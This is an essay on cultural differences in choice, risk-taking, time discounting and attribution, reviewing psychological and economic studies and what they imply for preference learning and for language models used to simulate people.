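The remaining possibility was restraint, meaning that Indian students deliberately held back from choosing what they liked. Savani and colleagues favour this interpretation but had not tested it. If someone gives their own liking only 60% of its usual weight in every decision, the Boltzmann formula is the same as if β were cut to 60%, so no amount of choice data can distinguish restraint from carelessness. Savani and colleagues suggest distracting people while they choose. Restraint takes effort, so distraction should bring restrained people's choices closer to their ratings, but move careless people's choices further away.

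When a person's choice departs from their preferences, a system would need to know whether the cause was noise or deliberate restraint. Correcting for noise helps people get what they were aiming at, but the same correction would push people who practise restraint toward things they had decided not to pursue.

### Experiments on norms

*When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015) reports four later experiments that returned to social expectations. The researchers first asked 98 Americans and 90 Indians about Rita, an invented young professional. Some read that Rita chose clothes, food and music purely by personal taste. Others read that she also considered what was practical and how others would see the choice. People in both countries thought their society would approve more of the second Rita (6.0 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale), and the difference did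 not vary detectably between countries. Even 5.5 is on the approving side, so this is a mild norm. If Indians and Americans believe in much the same norm, they might differ in how much it influences their choices.

The next experiment repeated the on-screen choices with 53 students at Stanford and 59 in Bangalore. After each choice, students said whether it had been easy or difficult. For some students, small drawings of smiling and frowning eyes, which are supposed to make people feel watched, appeared under the two answers. The Indian students chose a top-rated item in 75% of trials without the eyes and 68% with them. The Americans' rates were 83% and 87%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

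The other two experiments used paid online workers, who are closer to the annotators behind some feedback datasets. In both, participants rated 40 pairs of shoes and then chose from ten sets of four. In the first, between rating and choosing, some typed out a paragraph saying that their society approves of people who follow their own preferences, and others typed one saying that it disapproves of people who follow only their own preferences. The Indian workers picked a favourite in 7.1 sets out of ten after the first paragraph and 6.5 after the second. The Americans picked a favourite in 7.5 sets after either paragraph. In the last experiment, participants received a false profile of their values. Earlier research suggested that people try to fit in when they learn they are unlike their compatriots, and try to stand out when they learn they are typical. Indian workers picked a favourite in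 6.5 sets when told they were unusual and 7.2 when told they were typical. The Americans' choices again barely changed.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain these results. Random slips should not depend on which paragraph someone has just typed, and the Indian workers who typed the disapproving one also reported paying less attention to their own tastes. The results also mean there is no single Indian β to measure, since the same people might follow their likings more closely in some settings than in others.

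The three experiments are not conclusive. In each, the claim rests on the Indian participants shifting more than the Americans. The p-values for that comparison, meaning the chance of a difference at least that large if none really existed, were 0.026, 0.035 and 0.037. All are only slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05. A drawing of eyes also had an effect when a real friend looking on had none, which is odd. And participants who had just typed that Indians disapprove of people who choose only by their own preferences could probably guess what the experimenter expected.

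Everyone in these studies rates the items first, and a person who has just called a pen their favourite may feel bound to take it. Uchida, Savani and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Always Choose What You Like?*, surveyed about 370 people each in Japan and the United States. The Americans agreed much more strongly with statements about, for example, losing face by acting against their own opinions in front of others. So part of the American 84% may reflect a social norm that favours consistency, and American choices would then be a less direct measure of what Americans like than they appear.

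### Japan, replications and who took part

The Indian result only partly matched what Uchida and colleagues found in Japan, so it can't be assumed to hold across Asia or in every society that psychologists call collectivist. They ran the on-screen choice experiment with 51 students in Japan and 42 at Columbia University. Without social cues, the Japanese students followed their ratings less closely than the Americans, like the Indian students. But drawings of faces raised the Japanese students' consistency to the American level, whereas the eyes had lowered consistency in Bangalore. Uchida and colleagues speculate that the presence of others brings a person's own preferences to mind in Japan, but turns attention to what others expect in India. An engineer who applied the same correction in both countries would make a system's inferences about preferences worse in one of them.

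No independent team appears to have repeated the original pen experiment. The closest thing to a replication is the 2015 study's condition without eyes, where the two figures, 83% and 75%, differ in the expected direction but not significantly (p = 0.10). The Japanese study shares an author with the Indian ones.

Outside researchers have retested a related claim, that Americans are more likely than Indians to see everyday actions as choices. *What counts as a choice?*, by Savani, Markus and colleagues, found this difference in a set of five studies in 2010. The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists three attempts, of which one failed, one gave mixed results and one succeeded, closely matching the original averages. This record is middling, and it concerns how people describe their actions, not whether they pick what they like.

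The participants were also unusual. The Mumbai students attended prestigious colleges, had college-educated parents, and spent about 2,500 rupees a month on extras. Savani and colleagues wanted two groups with similar lives so that income or unfamiliarity with shopping would be less likely to explain a difference between them. They warn against applying the results beyond educated, urban young people or beyond ordinary consumer goods. The difference between a farmer in Bihar and a Californian student might be larger or smaller than the difference between these two groups.

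Class can produce a similar pattern within a country. Savani and colleagues describe earlier research in which middle-class European Americans liked a pen more if they had chosen it themselves, but working-class European Americans did not. On that measure, the working-class Americans resembled the students in Mumbai.

For larger decisions, the evidence is mostly what people say they would do. In a 1995 survey that Savani and colleagues cite, about half of the Indian respondents said they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they did not love, compared with 5% of the Americans.

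### Whether to learn from choices at all

An economist could object that none of this shows anyone choosing against their preferences. Savani and colleagues measured liking, but economists often use "preference" for a total evaluation, which includes everything that bears on the choice, including family and propriety. On that definition, the Indian students chose what they preferred, and liking was only part of that preference. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues that economists can keep defining preferences through choices if they accept a limited role for mental states such as beliefs. But Thoma's later *Reply to Hausman* (2023) contends that the best explanations of what people do often cite partial evaluations, which concern particular aspects of the options.

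The dispute is partly about the word "preference", but engineers can't avoid it. A system that predicts what a student will buy next needs the student's total evaluation, while one that picks a surprise present may do better with what the student likes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered and points out that this leaves unclear which layer a system should treat as authoritative.

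Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences of any kind are the wrong target. They treat a preference as a bare ranking that people construct from their reasons and values in three steps. A person evaluates the options on several standards, weighs those standards against each other if they can, and then decides. Choices record only the last step, so a system trained on them does not learn the reasons, and without the reasons it cannot tell how the person would want it to act in a new situation. The student with the red and blue shirts is an example.

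Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people's preferences depend on the norms around them, some of which are oppressive, and adapt to what is available. A woman may want little because she has never been allowed more, and satisfying her preferences may not be good for her. They would therefore have AI systems follow standards suited to the systems' social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* similarly recommends treating values as things that people build in particular social and cultural settings.

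They accept that a reward function can suit narrow decisions, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. But choosing a pen is surely just as narrow a decision, and liking predicted that choice less well in Mumbai than in California. A narrow task therefore does not by itself make choices a reliable measure of liking.

The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that systems still need choices as evidence, even if they stop treating them as a target. Liking was still by far the best predictor of which pen the Indian students took. They chose their favourite of five pens 62% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random picking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that machines can learn a standard from data about preferences. They also point out that RLHF annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as truthfulness, rather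 than choosing something for themselves. If so, the annotators' task is closer to rating the cups and umbrellas than to taking a pen home, and the two groups were about equally consistent when rating. The difference Savani and colleagues found may therefore matter less for RLHF than for systems that learn from what people buy, watch or click.

Their alternatives also depend on culture. One is to give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. The Indian students took longer over their choices, so this rule would treat a decision to pass over a favourite as carefully considered. It may have been, but the delay alone cannot show that. The ideal of a good assistant raises the same question. If a student wants a red shirt that their parents would dislike, an assistant that follows the disjoint model orders it, while one that follows the conjoint model at least mentions the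 parents. The people negotiating the standard would have to decide which of the two was being helpful.

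## Risk-taking and learning from reward in eleven countries

In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) tested 561 people, about 51 in each of Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. The experimenters set the payoffs, whereas the students in Mumbai and California had chosen among pens and shoes whose worth only they could judge. Participants had to learn some payoffs by trial and error and could read others. People in every country made the same mistake when they learned by trial and error, but their willingness to take risks when they could read the odds varied by country.

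### Learning what the icons pay

Participants first saw eight abstract icons in four fixed pairs. They chose from each pair 30 times, and after each choice they saw how many points each icon in the pair had given. In two of the pairs, an icon gave either 10 points or nothing, and in the other two it gave either 1 point or nothing. In every pair, the better icon gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Anllo and colleagues converted points into money at a rate tied to the price of a student lunch in each country.

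The experimenters then regrouped the icons into new pairs and stopped showing the results. One new pair set the worse icon from a ten-point pair against the better icon from a one-point pair. The ten-point icon was worth 2.5 points on average and the one-point icon 0.75, but people picked the ten-point icon 33% of the time. Participants in all 11 countries did worse than if they had chosen at random, and no two countries differed reliably.

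The likely explanation is that people remember how good an option was compared with the one shown with it, and lose track of how much reward it gave. For example, someone might like the best dish in a bad canteen as much as the worst dish in a good restaurant, even if the restaurant dish tastes better, because the canteen dish was usually the right choice.

The original pairs point the same way. People chose the better icon about 80% of the time whether the prize was ten points or one. The Boltzmann rule has trouble with this, because the average payoffs differed by 5 points in the ten-point pairs and by 0.5 in the others. Getting 80% right with a gap of 0.5 takes a β of about 2.8, and with that β people should almost never go wrong when the gap is 5. (Some of the errors in both kinds of pair come from early trials, when nobody could yet know which icon was better.)

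A system that observed the new pairs and assumed that people choose by expected value would conclude that they preferred the one-point icon. Knowing the choice set would not help, since the system would need to know which icon each option had been paired with earlier. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that even methods that model human error have assumed that a person's policy stays fixed over time, which is false of someone still learning what the icons are worth.

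Across all the new pairs, the test for a country effect gave p = 0.049, right at the threshold, but models that ignored country explained the choices better once Anllo and colleagues penalised extra complexity. They chose the sample size to show that each country did worse than chance, and detecting differences between countries is harder. With 51 people per country and this much spread between individuals, two countries' rates would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant on the usual test, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Countries did differ in how well people learned the original pairs, though everyone learned them.

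### The same options with the odds on display

In the second task, cards showed the size and probability of each prize. Participants faced the four regrouped pairs again and also chose between a sure point and various chances of ten points. On the pair that had misled them, they now picked the better option about 60% of the time.

As the chance of winning ten points fell from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%, the share of choices favoring the ten points over one sure point fell from 94% to 79%, 72% and 53%. A 25% chance of ten points is worth 2.5 points on average, so nearly half of the choices at that level gave up more than half of the expected payoff for certainty. How quickly people switched to the sure point varied between countries.

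Anllo and colleagues summarised this with a scaling parameter, ν (the Greek letter nu), which runs from 0 to 1. A prize of ten points counts as 10ν, while a prize of one point still counts as 1. The subjective value of a chance p of ten points is therefore

V = p · 10 · ν.

At ν = 1 the person takes points at face value, and at ν = 0.1 ten points count for no more than one. In the lotteries, the median ν ranged from 0.28 in Chile to 0.62 in Israel, and countries differed significantly (p = 0.004). Anllo and colleagues fitted a separate ν to the trial-and-error task and found only weak evidence that countries differed (p = 0.066). People's ν in one task was almost unrelated to their ν in the other (correlation 0.08), so caution about gambles does not explain the mistake with the icons.

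These results don't show that culture made the Chilean students cautious. Participants answered questionnaires about individualism, religion and social status, but none of these measures predicted ν on its own. National indices of development and cultural distance were slightly better predictors, but the correlations were small. Inattention does not explain the results either, because they held after Anllo and colleagues excluded the 124 people who had ever chosen an option that was worse in every respect.

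### What a system would infer from two cautious people

Two imaginary participants, Ana with a ν of 0.28 and Noa with a ν of 0.62, can each choose between one point for certain and a 25% chance of ten. The gamble is worth 0.25 × 10 × 0.28 = 0.70 to Ana, so she prefers the certain point, and 0.25 × 10 × 0.62 = 1.55 to Noa, so she prefers to gamble.

Suppose a system takes the points at face value and estimates only how consistently each woman chooses. It values the gamble at 2.5, which is 1.5 more than the sure point, so with a β of 1 it predicts that both women will gamble 82% of the time. If both actually have a β of 1, Noa gambles 63% of the time and Ana 43%. The system can fit Noa's choices by lowering her β to 0.37, as if she were careless. No positive β fits Ana's choices, because she takes the sure point more often than the gamble. The closest the system can get is a β of zero, which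 would mean that Ana doesn't care about points at all.

A more flexible system might learn how much each woman values a ten-point prize while still assuming that she chooses by expected value. After enough choices, it would estimate 2.8 for Ana and 6.2 for Noa, and it would predict their gambles very well. But both women may value ten points at ten and simply dislike gambling. In that case, the system's error would appear only in choices without risk. Most reward learners add rewards together, so this one would trade Ana's guaranteed ten-point prize for three guaranteed one-point prizes, because 3 is more than 2.8. It would trade Noa's for seven.

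The lottery task can't show which account is right. It included a choice between a sure ten points and a sure one point, but a person would take the ten under either account.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

The samples in each of the 11 countries were small, and the participants were young and almost all university-educated. Larger studies give a better idea of how differently people around the world treat risk and delay.

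The best-known alternative to expected value is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and give small probabilities too much weight. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on 13 contrasts between questions, and 12 of these replicated in the pooled data. In each country, at least 77% of the contrasts replicated. Most effects were weaker than in 1979, and the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains but seek it with losses, was unreliable. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices and expected utility theory for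 about 44%, but Kahneman and Tversky had chosen the questions to show where expected utility theory fails. Fourteen of the countries were European and none was African.

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, covered a wider spread of countries and paid participants real money, with expected earnings of about €18. They asked 2,939 students in 30 countries to choose between lotteries and a range of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched to the sure amount showed how much the lottery was worth to them. The researchers used many such points to estimate each student's sensitivity, meaning how closely the weight given to an outcome follows its probability, and pessimism, meaning a general tendency to value gambles low. Low sensitivity and loss aversion appeared in every country, and across the whole sample a loss weighed about 1.9 times as much as an equal gain. The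 main difference between countries was that students in poorer ones took more risks.

Students are not typical of their countries, so *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is a useful check. It reports the representative surveys mentioned earlier, of 80,000 people in 76 countries. The researchers measured risk-taking by combining people's rating of their own willingness to take risks with five hypothetical choices between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a prize. They measured patience in a similar way, with choices between money today and more money in a year.

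In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond to delay. They asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between options such as $500 now and $550 in a year, with amounts adjusted to local incomes. They scored each person from 0 (always willing to wait for gains and to pay debts early) to 19 (never willing). They also checked for anomalies such as present bias, which is extra impatience when the wait would start now.

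| Study | What it measured | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| L'Haridon and Vieider | Sensitivity to probability | Over 30% |
| L'Haridon and Vieider | Pessimism about gains | 13.3% |
| L'Haridon and Vieider | Optimism about losses | 6.4% |
| Falk and colleagues | Willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Falk and colleagues | Patience | 13.5% |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | Discounting score | At most 20% |
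| Ruggeri and colleagues | Individual delay anomalies | 2–8% |

Most of the variation in willingness to take risks is between people who live in the same country. If country explains 9% of the variance, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their willingness by only about 5%. Even if it explains 30%, the reduction is about 16%. Observing a few of the user's own choices would probably reduce the error more.

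Average discounting scores still differed widely between the countries at the extremes, from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Argentine participant would discount more than a randomly chosen Japanese one about 92% of the time. A discount factor that suited one sample would suit very few people in the other.

Any national figure copied into a human model also depends on how researchers measured it. L'Haridon and Vieider's fitted curve for their whole sample implies that the average student treats a 25% chance of a gain as if it were 33%. A 25% chance of ten points would then be worth about 3.3 points, but participants in Anllo and colleagues' lotteries chose a single sure point instead nearly half the time. The stakes and format were different, which evidently matters a lot. Studies can also disagree about which countries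 are cautious. L'Haridon and Vieider found some of the greatest pessimism about gains in the United States and Australia, but Falk and colleagues found that the United States, Canada and Australia, taken together, were more willing to take risks than the world average.

In L'Haridon and Vieider's data, people in poorer countries take more risks, but within a country, richer people usually take more. An engineer who applied the national pattern to individual users' incomes would adjust in the wrong direction. National income and a few other economic indicators accounted for between 43% and 70% of the differences between countries, depending on the parameter. The best-known scales of national culture, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, explained almost none of them.

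### A mistake to correct or a preference to respect

The participants who preferred the one-point icon were wrong by their own standards, since they mostly chose the other option once they could see the odds. Ana's caution is harder to call a mistake, because she took the sure point when she could already see the odds.

A preference learner has to account for a person's caution in either the reward R or the planner p, in Armstrong and Mindermann's notation. Anllo and colleagues' formula puts it in the reward, by making extra points count for less. L'Haridon and Vieider value money at its face amount and put caution in the way people weigh probabilities. They quote the economist Menahem Yaari, who called risk aversion and the declining value of extra wealth "horses of different colors". People can dislike uncertainty whether they are rich or poor, whereas losing a sheep hurts more if you own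 only a few.

For small stakes, L'Haridon and Vieider's choice seems better. A point in Anllo and colleagues' study was worth about half a euro cent, so the ten-point prize came to less than five cents. It is hard to believe that anyone values the fifth cent much less than the first. But putting caution in the planner does not make it an error. Ana may understand the odds perfectly and be cautious because she hates the thought of ending up with nothing.

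Her caution could be an error or part of what she wants, and her past choices fit both readings. If she asks an assistant to choose for her, it will take the gamble under the first reading and the sure point under the second.

The case for correcting her is strongest when decisions are small and frequent. Over 100 independent choices like this one, gambling would earn about 250 points on average and playing safe exactly 100, and the chance of gambling earning less is well under one in a thousand. Someone who saw those totals might well change their policy, and asking them whether they would is a fair test of whether the policy was a mistake. The argument doesn't apply to a farmer deciding whether to stake this year's harvest on a new seed, because the farmer may not be able to repeat the choice that many times.

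L'Haridon and Vieider's data hint at which parts of a risk attitude are errors. Students with higher grades were more sensitive to probabilities and less averse to losses, as one would expect if low sensitivity and loss aversion partly reflect trouble with numbers. But these students did not have a greater taste for risk and, if anything, were slightly more pessimistic about gains. So low sensitivity looks more like an error than pessimism does, and it is also one of the traits that varied most between countries. This evidence is only suggestive, since grades are a rough measure of reasoning and some students had more training in mathematics than others.

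Some economists object to correcting people's choices at all. Sugden (2022) argues that the concepts of "true preference" and "bias" have no empirical grounding, though researchers may still need to tidy up inconsistent survey answers to get a usable measure of welfare. Bernheim proposes a welfare criterion that respects choices directly, without possibly unverifiable assumptions about a person's underlying objectives. These are good reasons not to correct Ana's caution, but they are less persuasive for the icons, because the participants lacked an accurate idea of what they were choosing. Researchers can call that a mistake without claiming to know anyone's hidden preferences.

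Engineers can postpone the decision by estimating risk attitude separately from reward. Tung, Wu and colleagues tried this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), using a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of actions, each with many possible outcomes, including the occasional collision. Some users followed expected utility and others prospect theory. When users followed prospect theory, a Bradley–Terry learner that assumed expected utility kept choosing noticeably worse actions even with more data, while a learner that also estimated their risk attitude steadily improved. With expected-utility users, the simpler learner did better because the extra parameters slowed the other's learning. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested either learner on people.

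Even with this method, designers must decide how the system should use a person's risk attitude. Tung and colleagues compared the robot's action with the one the simulated user would have chosen, which treated a user's exaggerated fear of rare collisions as something to respect. If they had compared it with the action that was best on average, the same robot would have scored worse for sharing that fear.

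Applying one standard to everyone does not make the choice culturally neutral. A system that corrected all its users' choices to maximize expected value would overrule Ana but not Noa. The medians in Anllo and colleagues' samples suggest that it would overrule people in Chile more often than people in Israel. A system that respected every risk attitude would avoid this, but it would also preserve any real errors, which may be more common in some countries than in others.

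Delay raises the same problem, and apparent impatience may also be a sensible response to local conditions. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 paid a year from now will buy what $367 buys today, so $500 now is worth more. Ruggeri and colleagues found steeper discounting where inflation was very high, and they describe such choices as rational in a bad financial environment. Falk and colleagues told their respondents to assume no inflation, which should remove some of this effect from their figures if people managed to follow the instruction. A savings assistant that ignored inflation would treat a user's response to it as impatience and try to correct it. It might also store a low discount factor as a fact about the user, and then wrongly predict that they would never spend four years training to be a doctor.

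## How observers in different cultures explain behaviour

A savings assistant that attributes a user's behaviour to impatience when inflation is the cause makes an error that people also make about each other. When a driver cuts in, a passenger may decide that the driver is rude. Psychologists call this dispositional attribution because it explains the act by what the person is like. The passenger may instead suppose that the driver is rushing to a hospital, which is situational attribution. People commonly explain too much by character, a tendency psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, or correspondence bias.

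Engineers are observers too, so if cultures differ in how much they attribute behaviour to character rather than circumstances, a human model that seems natural to an engineer may seem odd to the people it describes.

### The early studies

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller asked Americans and Hindus in India to describe good and bad things that people they knew had done, and to explain why they had done them. About 40% of the American adults' reasons concerned lasting traits, compared with under 20% of the Indian adults'. American and Indian children hardly differed at ages eight and eleven. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on Miller's data, shows that older Americans referred more to character and older Indians more to context. This suggests that people learn these ways of explaining behaviour as they grow up.

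Miller's participants described different acts, but Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, showed American and Chinese students the same short cartoons. In some, one fish swam apart from a group and could be seen as leading the others or fleeing from them. The Americans saw more internal causes and the Chinese more external ones. The two groups did not differ over cartoons of physical events, so the difference was not in how they saw causes in general.

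Morris and Peng also compared newspaper reports of the same murders. English-language papers wrote more about the killer's character, while Chinese-language papers wrote more about the circumstances. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents weighed these two kinds of cause differently, and differed over whether different circumstances might have prevented the killings.

Later researchers used the fish to test whether one person can explain behaviour in both ways. They showed participants pictures of Chinese culture, American culture or plain landscapes, then asked why one fish was swimming apart. The *Supplemental Materials* to a replication give scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more internal explanations.

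| Participants | Chinese pictures | American pictures | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (120) | 2.74 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Mainland Chinese students (300) | 2.98 | 3.31 | 3.22 |
| Older mainland adults (300) | 2.88 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

The pictures made a reliable difference in the first two groups but not among the older adults. In both groups the difference came from the Chinese pictures, which moved people away from the landscape score. If this is right, a person's country does not fix how they explain an act, and their explanations can change within a single afternoon. But experiments with subtle cues have a poor record of replication, and some participants may have guessed what the pictures were for.

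### What later tests support

Based on the early work, the National Academies' *Cultural Variations in Cognition* made the strong claim that the fundamental attribution error "fails to occur" in India, China and Japan. A 1999 review by Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan concluded more cautiously that people in East Asia do explain behaviour by character, but also give more weight to the situation, particularly when it is obvious.

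In *Cultural Similarities and Differences*, Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett measured dispositional and situational thinking separately. Koreans relied on dispositions as much as Americans did, both when predicting what someone would do and when rating general theories of behaviour, but the two groups differed in how much weight they gave the situation.

The largest test is Klein and colleagues' *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments in dozens of places. In one experiment, participants read an essay for or against the death penalty, learned that the writer had been assigned that side, and then estimated the writer's real attitude on a 15-point scale. In the original study, American students placed the supporting and opposing writers 7.5 points apart, and Japanese students placed them 2.3 points apart. In the replication, 7,197 people placed them 6.5 points apart. The effect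 was 1.81 standard deviations in samples from WEIRD countries and 1.84 in the rest, and it was statistically significant in every sample.

In *A Problem in Theory and More*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues argue that *Many Labs 2* was badly designed to detect cultural differences. The United States accounted for 39% of its participants, and the average participant's country was culturally closer to the United States than Germany is. Most participants were students or online workers. The analysis also grouped India and China with Uruguay and Costa Rica. In simulations of an effect of ordinary size, this design usually missed a cultural difference even when the effect disappeared in the most culturally distant countries.

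The last point matters less for the essays, where the effect was about five times the ordinary size, because the simulations did better with large effects. The narrow range of participants is a more serious problem. Even so, the claim that the error does not occur outside the West looks wrong, at least among educated people. Cultures could still plausibly differ in how readily people think of the situation.

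The contrast between person and situation may also be too simple. *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* argues that Americans mainly see individuals as agents, while people elsewhere may see groups, deities or fate as agents. Someone who blames an employee's fraud on the company's greed is citing both the employee's situation and the company's character. Explanations also vary within countries, as *Developing a Cultural Theory of Mind* describes for the United States.

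### Which acts count as choices

An observer has to decide that an action was a choice before asking what the choice reveals. Savani and colleagues examined this judgment in a set of 2010 studies, whose mixed replication record was mentioned earlier. In one study, 90 Americans and 128 Indians recalled things they had done and said whether each had been a choice. Some participants recalled personal actions and others recalled actions involving other people. The Americans called 83% of the personal actions and 82% of those involving other people choices, compared with 61% and 71% for the Indians.

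*Many Labs 2* repeated this with 122 people in Indian university laboratories, and the difference between the two kinds of action disappeared, with participants counting 63% of each as choices. Across all the university laboratories the figures were 74% and 82%, so the Indian participants still seem to have counted fewer of their actions as choices. The successful replication that FORRT lists supports the same broad claim. Indian participants clicked less often than Americans when the task concerned choices, but not in a control task, so they were not simply slower to click.

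Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats every recorded action as a choice. If the choice set holds only one option, the Boltzmann rule gives that option a probability of exp(βr)/exp(βr) = 1 whatever its reward r, so the action gives no information about reward. But if a man attends a cousin's wedding without ever considering missing it, and the system lists staying at home as an option, it will infer that he prefers going to staying at home.

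These studies show that what counts as a choice is partly a matter of interpretation. They don't show what was in anyone's choice set, because a person may weigh up an action and still not call it a choice. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019) notes that some people felt they had a choice even when the experimenter offered a single option. Savani reports in *Implications of a Choice Mindset for Cognition, Emotion, Motivation, and Policy* that people thinking in terms of choices put more responsibility on the individual and less on the context. An engineer trained to see all behaviour as choice might likewise give too little weight to context.

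### An employee who stays late

An employee decides at six each evening whether to stay at work or go home. Let w be how much more they like staying than leaving, and let d be the strength of an obligation not to leave before their superior does. With a β of 1, the Boltzmann rule gives

P(stay) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w + d · s))]

where s is 1 if the superior is still there and 0 if not. Suppose w is −1, so the employee would rather go home, and d is 3. They stay on 88% of the evenings when the superior is there and on 27% of the others.

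A system with no term for obligation goes wrong as follows.

1. It records how often the employee stays. If the superior works late four evenings in five, the figure is 76%.
2. It looks for the reward that makes this figure most probable. The only quantity in its formula that can explain staying is the employee's own liking for it.
3. It solves for that quantity and gets a gap of about 1.1 in favour of staying, when the true value of w is −1.
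4. It acts on the result. An assistant might fill the employee's evenings with work while the superior is on holiday, and expect them to be pleased.

The people who read the death penalty essays made a milder version of this mistake. They knew that the writer had not chosen which side to argue, but they still inferred the writer's attitude from the essay. The system does worse because it cannot represent the assignment.

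With the term d added, the system also records whether the superior is there and compares evenings with and without the superior. The employee stays on 27% of evenings when the superior is absent, so w is −1. The employee stays on 88% of evenings when the superior is present, so w + d is 2 and d is 3. The system now correctly predicts that the employee will usually go home while the superior is on holiday.

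This works only because the superior sometimes leaves first. If the superior never did, the data would fix the sum at 2 but not how much of it comes from obligation. The employee might love the work and feel no obligation, or hate it and feel a great deal. Reward in general has the same problem, because behaviour alone does not determine it. The system could also confuse obligation with workload, because if the superior stays late when the office is busy, the employee may be staying to finish something.

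Engineers also can't estimate d in one country and reuse it in another. Savani and colleagues' experiments with reminders of norms suggest that two offices might have the same rule about leaving but very different values of d.

A system can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose its designers have heard that people in some country are dutiful and fix d at 3 for everyone there. A colleague who enjoys the work (w = 2) and feels no obligation (d = 0) also stays on 88% of evenings with the superior present. The system infers from those evenings that w is −1 and starts protecting the colleague from work they like.

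Even with a correct d, the assistant still has to decide what to do. If the employee stays out of fear of a bad appraisal, they would probably welcome an excuse to leave. Someone with a conjoint view of agency may regard meeting the obligation as their own goal, so an excuse wouldn't help them. Pressure and freedom may also affect people differently. Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018) found that cues emphasising autonomy raised motivation to work among American professionals and lowered it among Indian ones. Separating w from d lets the assistant predict what the employee would do without the superior, which may not be what the employee thinks they ought to do.

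### Inferring goals from movement

Human models probably do not differ completely between cultures, because infants expect people to act efficiently before they have had much time to learn their culture's theories of behaviour. An observer with this expectation who sees someone reach around a barrier can infer that the person wants what is behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) relies on a similar assumption.

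People are often inefficient, and observers allow for that. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that people quickly learn how a particular agent tends to move and discount those habits when inferring its goals. Participants were more likely to attribute an extra movement to a goal if it was unusual for that agent, even when the paths were objectively equally inefficient. Engineers could build this into a preference-learning system by comparing each person's behaviour with their own baseline instead of a universal standard of efficiency.

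But efficiency tells us where someone is trying to go, and much less about why. A woman who takes the shortest route to the office on a Sunday clearly means to get there, but her route would look the same whether she loved her job or dreaded her manager. The attribution studies are about why people act, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Cultural differences in attribution probably matter little for a robot that predicts where a pedestrian is heading, and more for an assistant that decides which jobs to recommend.

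It is hard to say how much of the way people explain behaviour is shared across cultures. Bender and Beller, in *Culture and Causal Cognition*, point out that researchers have rarely studied the role of culture in causal reasoning. Evidence is therefore limited for claims of both universality and difference.

### Language models as observers

Developers also use language models to simulate users and predict how people will react, which introduces the models' own assumptions. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They had records of real choices for 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

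When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4-Turbo predicted people best, with a correlation of 0.64 between its predictions and their choices. When GPT-4o was asked about monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had done. Predictions made without step-by-step reasoning didn't describe people well either, and GPT-4-Turbo's looked as if it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

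Liu, Geng and colleagues then reversed the task by asking the models to infer what someone liked from the set of objects that person had picked. Across 47 such cases, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also assume others are more rational than they really are, so a model can agree almost perfectly with human observers and still be wrong about the person observed. Asking annotators whether a model's inferences seem sensible would not expose this error.

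These results describe models from 2024, which companies have since replaced. Among the five, the more capable models mostly followed expected value more closely, but that trend may not have continued. The assumption is also not inherent to language models, since other researchers had already greatly improved one model's predictions by fine-tuning it on the same gambling data. If a current model still predicts that people will maximise expected value, it will be least accurate for cautious people, and the lotteries in eleven countries suggest that cautious people are more common in some places than in others.

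Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested newer models on conflicts between custom and personal preference. In one scenario, the model has to choose whether a guest at a meal in India waits for the host to begin or starts while the food is hot. They built 318,720 versions by varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people and which of them preferred to ignore the custom. The six main models included GPT-5.4-mini and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

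Mistral almost always chose custom over preference, even when both people preferred to ignore the custom. Llama chose preference most often, followed by GPT. Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Llama favoured preference most in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and custom most in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

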